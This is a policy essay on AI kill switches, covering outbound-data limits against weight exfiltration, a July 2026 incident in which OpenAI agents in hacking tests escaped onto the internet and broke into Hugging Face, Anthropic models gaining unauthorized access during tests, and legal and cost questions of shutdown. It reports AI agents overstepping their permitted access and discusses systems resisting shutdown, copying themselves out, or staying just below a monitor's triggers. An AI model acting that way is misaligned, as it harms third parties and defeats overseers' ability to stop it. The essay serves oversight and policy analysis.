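Such limits are practical because text is tiny compared with weights. Suppose an agent produces 500 bytes of text a second, or 4 kilobits, which is much faster than anyone reads. If one copy of the model runs 50 agents, together they need 200 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending one terabyte would take about 15 months.

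A large site makes this harder. Ten thousand H100s could run about 770 copies of the model, which at 200 kilobits per second each would need 154 megabits per second in total. A system that controlled all the copies could send a different piece of the weights from each one and get all the weights out in about 14 hours. The operator therefore needs a limit on each machine's outgoing traffic and an alarm on the building's total.

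Speed limits also miss slow leaks. At 1 megabit per second, a machine sends only about 11 gigabytes a day, which might look like normal traffic. A running total of the data sent would catch this better. For example, the operator could cut the connection once a machine had sent data equal to a tenth of the model's size, unless somebody had approved the transfer.

A limit on network traffic burdens both legitimate users and the developer. Agents that produce video or move large files need far more capacity than agents that write text. Developers would also want a fast route for sending new weights to their own data centers, and an intruder might try to use it. The limit also doesn't stop a thief who carries out a storage drive.

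The more important gap is that many harmful acts don't require copying the weights. An agent can send a damaging message in a fraction of a second, too fast for any switch to stop it. People have to restrict in advance what the agent can do, because the switch can only prevent further harmful acts.

### The July breach, day by day

The best record of a real response is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates.

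| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software server. They take it offline. |
| July 7 | The hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
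| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing its source. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its agents, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving this family of models. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version still running and shuts it down. |

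At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion about nine days after it began. Perez's count of four days starts from Hugging Face's announcement. In nine days, a connection of about 10 megabits per second could have sent a terabyte, though the agents are not known to have tried to copy their weights.

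Slow detection caused only part of the delay. Staff who investigated the June 27 alert, two weeks before the break-in, correctly linked the activity to the test but decided to let it continue. An internal team had also noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, but in early July incident-response leaders did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

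Restarting too early did as much harm as stopping too late. The staff had the right server offline on July 5, then blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume two days later. Agents were on the internet the next day. The final stage was also slow. It took nine days from July 20 to find and stop the last version of the model.

A power cut-off would have shortened only that final stage, and having one could not have made anyone use it on June 27. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But people who see many odd alerts can't treat each one as an emergency, and this one was much less clear at the time.

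### When nobody notices for months

Other incidents have taken longer to detect. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took two months to detect and report this, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was marked as spam.

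An earlier case took about seven months to detect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't identify the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

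With delays this long, even a strict limit on outgoing data may be too loose. A connection of 1.5 megabits per second could carry the whole terabyte in two months, and less than half a megabit per second would be enough in seven.

These incidents are an imperfect guide to how quickly people would detect an emergency. They did little harm, so nobody had an urgent reason to look, and people would notice a system attacking hospitals sooner. But none of the incidents seems to have involved a model working hard to stay hidden. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In all three cases, detection took longer than any plausible delay in opening a breaker, so faster monitoring would have helped more than a faster switch.

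### Letting the switch act by itself

Removing people from the decision is one way to save time. OpenAI has moved partway toward this with the monitoring described earlier. Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. The company aims to notify them within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

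OpenAI is building a system that would end a test if the people it paged did not respond within a short time. This is a dead man's switch that starts only after an alert. The company is also developing tools to halt every test of a given type at once. Such tools might have helped in July, when one version of the model kept running for days. Axios quotes the eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

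Under the present rules, notifying staff and deciding could together take an hour, and allowing ten minutes to carry out the decision brings the total to 70 minutes. That is fast enough to interrupt a transfer at 1 gigabit per second, which takes 2.2 hours, but far too slow at 10 gigabits per second. It would also have been fast enough in July if the monitoring had given a day's warning, as OpenAI claims it would have. But OpenAI already knew the details of that incident when it made the claim, so the claim is weaker evidence of how much warning the monitoring would give of the next one.

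An automatic rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27, when people chose not to. But it would also act on harmless alerts, where people would have used judgment, and each false alarm does some harm. A fixed rule is also predictable, so a system that learned what triggers a shutdown could stay just below the threshold. A suspicious person might still notice that something was wrong, even without being able to say which rule the system had broken.

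Automatic shutdown also depends entirely on the monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An automatic shutdown based on monitoring an agent's reasoning would become less reliable if that reasoning revealed less.

The choice can differ by action. An automatic trigger seems reasonable for cutting a machine's outgoing connection, because that is easy to reverse. If the trigger took one minute, only 75 gigabytes, or 7.5% of the weights, would have left even at 10 gigabits per second, and an incomplete file is of little use. People could then take longer to decide whether to cut the power, as long as the system could do no harm inside the building.

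### Could safeguards improve as AI does?

Some researchers doubt the need to hurry. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. Researchers can invent methods quickly, but organizations adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would give people time to notice failures while they are small and improve the safeguards.

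The events of 2026 partly support them. The July breach did limited harm and led to changes within weeks. The best models nearly always obey a signed request to stop. Defenders also have AI, which Hugging Face used to end the attack. Carlsmith's fear that warnings will become rare has not come true so far. Several came before the breach, but people did not act on them.

But slow adoption offers little protection from an unreleased system. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it reached other companies' machines from inside a test. A switch at the developer's own site has to be ready when the model first runs, which may be months before any customer sees it. Gradual progress is a good reason to expect that the first switches can be crude and improve with practice, but it is a weaker reason to delay installing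 them.

Another response is to slow AI development. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Perez, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and agreeing on checkpoints as AI reaches new levels of ability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed the company to accepting outside evaluators.

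Pacing would help mainly with construction. If switches will not be ready until August 2030 and Patel is right that AI will match the best AI researchers by about the end of 2028, the companies would have to gain around 20 months. Barnett and colleagues describe a more drastic way to gain time: halting production of new AI chips worldwide. A halt would be relatively easy to verify because only a few dozen highly advanced factories make these chips, but it would work less well the later it began.

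Slower development doesn't give people more time to react when a model that is already running has to be stopped. Perez similarly argues that some systems will fail and need to be stopped at any pace of development. Slower development does allow more time to build switches, but this helps only if people use that time to build them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the longest pause after the July breach. Two weeks is long enough to rehearse a shutdown but too short to order and install a breaker. The checkpoints could make better use of the time if each required a developer to shut down a working hall, within a set number of minutes, before training a more capable model.

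## Who may order a shutdown, and what does the law require?

A company that runs an AI system may switch it off whenever it chooses. The legal difficulty arises when the company refuses, or doesn't know that anything is wrong, and somebody else has to order the shutdown. Colgan and colleagues examined who in the United States could then have the system's electricity cut, and concluded that "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

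Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) summarizes the finding that legislators and regulators didn't write the power grid's rules for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site. They also didn't foresee that a computer acting on its own in one building could harm people thousands of miles away. Existing emergency powers, such as the Texas curtailment law and the Department of Energy's orders, address electricity shortages, so they allow or even encourage a data center to run on its own generators.

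### Going to court

Colgan and colleagues regard a court order as the realistic route to a shutdown. A prosecutor, a regulator or a victim would have to apply to a judge, say whom the order should bind and give a legal ground for it. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if sworn evidence shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days.

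Courts have helped to stop dangerous software before. In April 2011 the US Justice Department obtained a court order against the unknown operators of Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords from a very large number of computers. The order let the government replace the servers that controlled the program and reply with a command to stop whenever an infected machine made contact. The shutdown worked because investigators had already prepared the case and the program carried out such commands.

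A company that fights an order can delay it for weeks. In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, under a 1789 law that lets courts require third parties to assist. Apple contested the order, and after almost six weeks the government found another way into the phone and dropped the case. As a result, no higher court ruled on how far such orders can go.

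The white paper's hypothetical hacking agent would present both difficulties, preparation and third parties. The hospitals could prove that someone had broken in, but they would also have to trace the intrusion to one firm's agent, and that firm's logs look normal. An order against the original developer would achieve nothing, because the developer doesn't control the adapted agent. The most useful order would bind the colocation operator, which can open the breakers but, like Apple, has done nothing wrong.

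Heatmap adds that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while the authorities were still obtaining the order. Even an order signed within 24 hours could come too late, since sending out a terabyte of weights can take less than a day over a connection that is slow for a commercial building. A court order is therefore a reasonable tool only against an agent that can't move quickly, which is the case the white paper addresses.

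### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force a leading AI model offline. Perez gives the fullest account. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, programs that screened requests and sent those touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to selected organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure, through a joint program with the government.

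On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those who worked for the company. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government cited a demonstrated method of getting around the safeguards, but it did not disclose a specific finding about national security, publish the directive, or state its legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

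The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method the government had pointed to. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order. Perez notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this last step, restarting a system on the condition of evidence.

In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. The delay was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week before the Anthropic directive, recognizes the risks of leading models and agents but does not specify who may order one halted. It also states that it does not authorize requiring developers to get permission before developing new models.

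The June episode shows that the government can get a widely used model withdrawn when its developer cooperates and controls access to it. Anthropic complied with the order even though it thought the order was wrong. Closing off users' access was enough, so nobody had to cut the power. The episode did not test the harder cases, in which a company refuses, the weights have been stolen, or the model resists.

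Export control is also an awkward basis for an emergency stop. An order that bars foreign nationals from using a model does not prohibit running it, so it would not stop the white paper's hacking agent if only Americans operated it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an article by Alan Rozenshtein in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power to treat leading AI models as national-security assets, but no coherent framework for deciding when to use that power or by what standard.

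### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would supply such a standard. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, six weeks after the directive and two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on the website of Lieu's office, Lieu says it is imperative that the government has "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

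The bill would give the order-making power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four things would count:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
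- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary could then order the company to stop running the model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down, in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress on what it had ordered and why.

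Rules under the bill would require companies to maintain the ability to take each of these actions and to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. In writing those rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version.

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it filed within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling, no expiry date for the order and no conditions for restarting the model, which is surprising after Anthropic's 19-day argument over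 Fable 5.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be penalized up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For the smallest company covered, which would earn $500 million a year from its AI technology, that could be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which a determined company might pay for a while.

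### What the bill would miss

The bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and only systems developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Secretary could revise these definitions by rule. As they stand, the mid-sized firm in the hacking case would probably earn too little to be covered. The colocation operator, which can stop the agent, would also fall outside the bill if it only rented out space and electricity. The original developer might well be covered, but it has no means of stopping the agent.

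The bill also gives the government no authority over utilities or chip makers. It assumes the AI company can and will carry out the order. This supports Colgan and colleagues' complaint that current proposals neglect how to carry out a shutdown.

Another gap is that the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when they broke out in July, so the company could argue that the breach would not have justified a shutdown order, even though the sponsors cited it as a reason for the bill. Officials could reply that breaking into another company's machines is not part of any structured test. It would be better to settle this in the bill's text than during an emergency.

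In other respects the definition is very broad. A loss-of-control scenario needs no deaths or damage, and software often does things its developers did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as an AI system subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, but it doesn't limit the definition to them. A mishap like the deletion of Summer Yue's emails by an agent might qualify if it involved a large company's model. The requirement that orders be proportionate would then be the main protection against an excessive response.

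Lieu was pressing for quick passage in August, according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), another report on his office's website. By late September, Congress looked unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections, News From The States reported in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

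### California and other jurisdictions

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which defined a "full shutdown" and would have required developers of certain large models to be able to carry one out. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Newsom returned to the idea two years later, in September 2026, when he signed Executive Order N-9-26. The order called for an expert panel to develop safety measures, as Chen (2026) reports in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, but did not itself create a switch. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, cautioned that a kill switch might not be technically feasible.

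Newsom released the resulting plan on November 18. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes it as a wide-ranging set of policy recommendations, so it is not yet binding. According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), the state would be able to shut down AI agents in an emergency through several layers of intervention instead of a single switch. The plan also includes independent auditors and basic security standards.

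Companies in California would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. They would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. Faster reports would give officials a better chance of acting in time, but a company can report only what it has noticed. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the nine days OpenAI took to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents.

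Parag Amin, a lawyer whom Newsweek consulted, compares a required kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep. The comparison fits a duty to install a switch, but not the more contentious power to make an unwilling company use it. That power is closer to a fire chief's authority to order everyone out of a building.

In May 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the United Kingdom's Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill, which was then going through Parliament. The amendment would let the government turn off data centers as well as AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly reports that several other MPs supported it, as did the campaign group Control AI, whose head argued that a country unable to shut down a dangerous model is not truly sovereign over AI. Of the proposals here, only this one names data centers as something the government could switch off,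 which would bring it closest to a public power cut-off.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. "High-risk" refers mainly to particular uses, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure, so a general-purpose agent does not automatically qualify. Many of the act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in many cases until as late as December 2027.

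Article 14 covers the design of the system, so it does not give any official the power to shut it down. Article 26 requires an organization using a high-risk system to suspend it when there is reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can order a dangerous system off the market, but the procedure can allow up to 15 working days, which suits recalling a faulty product better than stopping an agent. Perez criticizes the act for not specifying who may order a suspension, what evidence is required or when the system may run again.

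In South Korea, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services, though Perez notes that this happens only when a government agency requests it. Like the European rules, the provision covers the service, not the electricity or chips behind it.

| Measure | Who could order a stop | Grounds | What the order would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
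| US export-control directive, June 2026 | Commerce Department | National security, with no specific finding disclosed | Foreign nationals' access to two models |
| AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | Large AI companies' models and users |
| California's recommendations, November 2026 | The state | An emergency | AI agents, through several layers of intervention |
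| UK amendment, May 2026 | The government | A dire emergency | Data centers and AI models |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No official; the organization using the system must suspend it | Reason to think that it presents a risk | High-risk AI systems |
| South Korea's informatization law | A government agency, by request | An emergency | Intelligent information services |

None of these measures uses the chips as a switch. The main US chip bill, as described earlier, expressly avoids requiring one.

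### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements and companies' own policies, from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve or when the system could resume. Perez also found that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provided for halting a model that was already running. OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown, which Axios reported in September, may mean that company practice is moving ahead of these documents.

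Perez also studied about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from different companies classified each case independently, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system.

Perez then asked what was missing where a stop had been possible but did not happen. The answer depended on the kind of harm:

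- With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. Somebody had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it.
- With vehicles, robots and AI agents, the missing element was mostly technical. The means of stopping the system did not exist or was not good enough.

This suggests that new legal powers would help most with harms that few people have in mind when they call for a kill switch. For agents, a statute would achieve little unless somebody also installed the equipment. Perez also found that people were more likely to stop more autonomous systems, possibly because a runaway machine is easier to recognize as an emergency than a biased score. The finding could also reflect which cases people report.

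These results are approximate. Two language models can make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two trained people. Judging whether somebody could have stopped a system also means imagining events that did not happen, often from a short news report. The 80% figure gives minor and deadly incidents the same weight. Still, only a large error would overturn the finding that most reported harms ran their course without anyone stopping the system.

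### Should a public official have this power?

The argument for public authority is strongest when the people who control the switch do not want to use it or have no reason to. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had belonged to a hostile or careless company, Hugging Face would have needed somebody with the power to order that company to stop them. Perez recommends an emergency public power over the infrastructure that AI systems run on, and a duty to keep a working means of stopping an agent at every point where it could act. Perez would also give supervising authorities and independent evaluators a right to see the evidence that a stop depends on.

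Governments can already order shutdowns of other dangerous technologies, and US law has more than one model for doing so. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order, while investigators were still examining two fatal crashes. Workplace-safety officials must ask a federal court to halt an imminently dangerous operation, and the court can allow time for an orderly shutdown. The aviation model is faster, but the workplace model requires a judge's approval, which matters more when a mistaken order would interrupt a service that millions of people use.

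Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in Lawfare's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers want kill switches but have not made clear who would use them, what they would shut off or when that would be justified. The June directive supports much of their objection. A single department issued it without fully disclosing its grounds, and it led to a worldwide withdrawal even though the order was about foreigners.

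The AI Kill Switch Act improves on the directive by naming the official who may order a shutdown, listing the possible actions and requiring the government to explain its decision to Congress. Its grounds would also have been hard to apply to the Fable 5 dispute, since none of the four kinds of incident clearly covers misuse by a person who gets around a model's safeguards. But the bill would not repeal the export-control powers, so a government that could not meet the new standard might use those powers instead.

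The objection that the loss-of-control definition is too broad is still fair, because the definition would let one cabinet member decide which unintended behavior is serious enough to justify an order. Requiring a judge to review the order within days, or setting an automatic expiry date, would limit that discretion. But if an order lapsed after three days, a dangerous system could resume running before the government had assembled its evidence, and a judge would depend on technical experts who might disagree.

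Officials would still intervene in these decisions if the law were left as it is. They have shown that they will use whatever power they have when sufficiently alarmed, which is a good reason to define that power beforehand. For the hacking case, the most useful addition would be a narrow power to order a data center's operator to disconnect particular racks for a few days, based on evidence from the victims. A judge would have to review the order before it could continue beyond that. Neither the House bill nor the EU's Articles 14 and 26 would provide this power.

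## What would a shutdown cost, and how could the switch be misused?

Disconnecting a few racks harms mainly the firm that leases them. If officials can't tell which racks matter, they may have to stop a whole building or withdraw a whole model, and many people unconnected to the danger then lose services they rely on. Officials are slower to use a switch that would do this much harm, and such a switch is also useful to anyone who wants to cause that harm.

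### Who loses service

Shutting down a shared data center stops everything its tenants run there, including work unrelated to AI. Withdrawing a popular model leaves the data centers running but cuts off that model's customers everywhere at once.

Two accidents in 2025 illustrate the first kind of loss. In September, a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, interrupted 647 public services by the first count, including postal banking and mobile identity cards. The fire directly damaged only 96 of the systems, and staff turned off the rest to protect them. Two weeks later, fewer than half were working again. In October, a software fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia disrupted British banks, the UK tax authority's website and American payment apps for much of a day.

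There is less evidence about what would happen if a leading model stopped. Perez argues that banks, hospitals and air carriers depend on AI providers more completely than earlier businesses depended on their suppliers. An airline that buys its aircraft still has its own engineers and flight data, whereas a hospital can't inspect the model it uses. Perez gives no figures for how much of these organizations' work would stop. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns of disruption to daily operations around the world and advises organizations to plan for it.

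The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June was a weak test of how disruptive a shutdown would be, because the model was three days old and few businesses could have come to depend on it. But the same order took Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to defend computer networks. If officials withdrew a model during a cyberattack, some defenders might lose a tool they were using to fight it.

### Why some shutdowns need a sequence

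An abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. A chemical reactor may hold hot material under pressure mid-reaction, and the pumps that keep it stable need power. If someone cuts the power, the reaction may run out of control or the plant may release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, which Perez calls a sequenced shutdown. A plant can still be fail-safe if each valve moves to a safe position when it loses power, but engineers have to work out those positions beforehand.

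In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also needed its air brakes, and a running locomotive kept up their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, without knowing that the air brakes depended on it. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

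Some rules let a system keep going until it reaches a safe place. The 2019 order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX allowed aircraft already in the air to fly on to their next planned landing. On current British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who chooses where to stop.

Cutting the power to AI chips can be dangerous if the model controls systems elsewhere, but it rarely endangers the building the chips are in. Perez imagines an agent that manages a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, shutting down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Stopping the agent would not restore the water immediately, because the plants would need days to restart.

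An orderly shutdown of an agent might go as follows:

1. Cut its connections for sending out large files.
2. Hand any equipment it controls to human operators.
3. Cancel its scheduled tasks and any instructions still waiting to run.
4. Copy its logs to storage that it cannot alter, since a sudden power cut can corrupt them.
5. Cut the power.

If officials delay the power cut to allow an orderly shutdown, they have to cut the AI's outside connections first, so that an AI that resists shutdown cannot use the delay to send out a copy of itself. It is better to build the orderly shutdown into the equipment the AI controls. For example, if a water plant's own controls return to a safe setting whenever the AI's commands stop arriving, officials can cut the AI's power at once.

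### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Officials will probably have to decide before they know whether a catastrophe is coming. Suppose they think it has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A shutdown costs *C* whether or not it works, and it prevents the catastrophe with probability *q*. Doing nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Shutting down has an expected loss of *C* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*, because the catastrophe can still happen if the shutdown fails. The shutdown is therefore worth ordering when

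*p* > *C* / (*q* × *L*).

The table gives the threshold for *p* when the loss is 100. The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to loss.

| Cost of the shutdown | Threshold if it works 80% of the time | Threshold if it works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31% | 1.25% |
| 1 | 1.25% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.75% | 15% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 50% |

As more hospitals, banks and public offices come to depend on a model, *C* rises and officials need stronger evidence before they shut it down, which usually takes longer to gather. The possible loss may also grow, since a system with more access can do more damage. If both grow in proportion, the threshold stays the same. But the cost of a shutdown is certain and immediate, so the person deciding may still give it more weight.

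Waiting also does harm, because *q* falls as a system spreads. Suppose that on Monday officials put *p* at 1% and *q* at 0.8. By Tuesday new evidence has raised *p* to 4%, but the system has copied itself and *q* has fallen to 0.2. With a cost of 1, *p* is below that day's threshold both times, so officials who follow the rule don't act on either day. A less disruptive first step would avoid this problem. If cutting the system's outgoing connection cost 0.5 and worked equally well on Monday, the threshold would be 0.63%, and officials would cut the connection that day.

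Representative Lieu makes a similar point in defending the AI Kill Switch Act. He writes that in June the government had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

A company acting in its own interest is likely to wait. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Suppose a company bears the whole cost of a shutdown but only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and other people bear the rest. With a switch that works 80% of the time, the company's threshold for shutting down is 12.5%, ten times the threshold for society as a whole.

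A rule that requires people to stop may not overcome this reluctance. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, but according to research that Perez cites, they do so only about 3% of the time. Public fear could have the opposite effect, leading officials who answer to voters to order a shutdown on weak evidence. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

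### Falling back on a weaker model

A provider can make a shutdown less disruptive by using a "safe fallback", in which it shuts off the dangerous model and temporarily moves users to a weaker one that people have better reason to trust. Suppose a hospital uses a leading model to sort patients' messages by urgency. If the provider finds that the model is acting against its instructions, it alerts the hospital and sends the messages to an older model, while the hospital assigns extra nurses to check the results.

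Redirecting the requests is the easy part, since in June Anthropic was already sending some of Fable 5's requests to a weaker model as a routine safeguard. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, officials would have to consider requiring measures such as moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

A fallback also needs spare chips, software that works with both models, and regular tests of the changeover. Suppose four providers each serve a quarter of all demand and each have 20% spare capacity. If one stops, the other three can absorb only 60% of its customers' work, so a tenth of total demand goes unserved. Somebody has to decide in advance which customers get priority, for example whether hospitals come before advertising agencies. Using a small model as the fallback eases the shortage because it needs far fewer chips.

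If a fallback cut the cost of a shutdown from 1 to 0.25, the threshold for the less reliable switch in the table would drop from 5% to 1.25%. Making that switch work 80% of the time instead of 20% would lower the threshold by the same amount, but might be much harder.

But a fallback fails if it runs in the building that has lost power. An earlier version of the dangerous model may share its flaws, and a weaker model may defend poorly against a stronger attacker. A weaker model may also make more mistakes on difficult work without its users noticing. Because a fallback makes shutdowns less disruptive, officials may order more of them without good reason.

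Perez would go further and require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running through an AI interruption, perhaps enough to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain water supplies. Perez finds that existing rules on emergencies and recovery don't require organizations to be able to work without AI. The supervising authority would also need its own plan, so that it didn't depend on the system it was shutting down. The minimum-service requirement would be expensive, because organizations would have to keep training people to do work that machines normally do.

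### Attackers who want to pull the switch

A switch that can stop an important service is a target for attackers. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that the House bill would build a point of failure into technology that banks, power grids and water systems increasingly use. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen make a similar argument in the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). They would rather lawmakers focus on testing, secure design and resilience.

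The danger a switch adds depends on who can reach it. A company can already turn off its own service, and a hand-operated breaker in a locked room gives a distant attacker nothing new. A remote command that works across a whole country is much more dangerous.

Dividing the keys to such a command among several people reduces the risk. Suppose five officials each hold a key. In an emergency, each has an 80% chance of answering within ten minutes, and attackers have a 5% chance each year of stealing any given key. The results below assume these chances are independent.

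| Keys needed | Chance that enough officials answer in time | Chance that attackers get enough keys in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 23% |
| Three of five | 94% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.003% |

Requiring three of five keys seems worthwhile, because it reduces the switch's reliability only from 80% to about 75%, which raises the threshold for using it from 1.25% to 1.33%. The case is weaker if all five keys use the same software, because one flaw might then expose them all. One person should still be able to open a local breaker, since a mistake there affects only one building.

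Perez points out that dividing the authority also gives an impostor more people to impersonate. Whoever receives an order has to check who sent it and whether that person is allowed to order that action. The check could delay a genuine order, or block it if the equipment that verifies the sender has failed.

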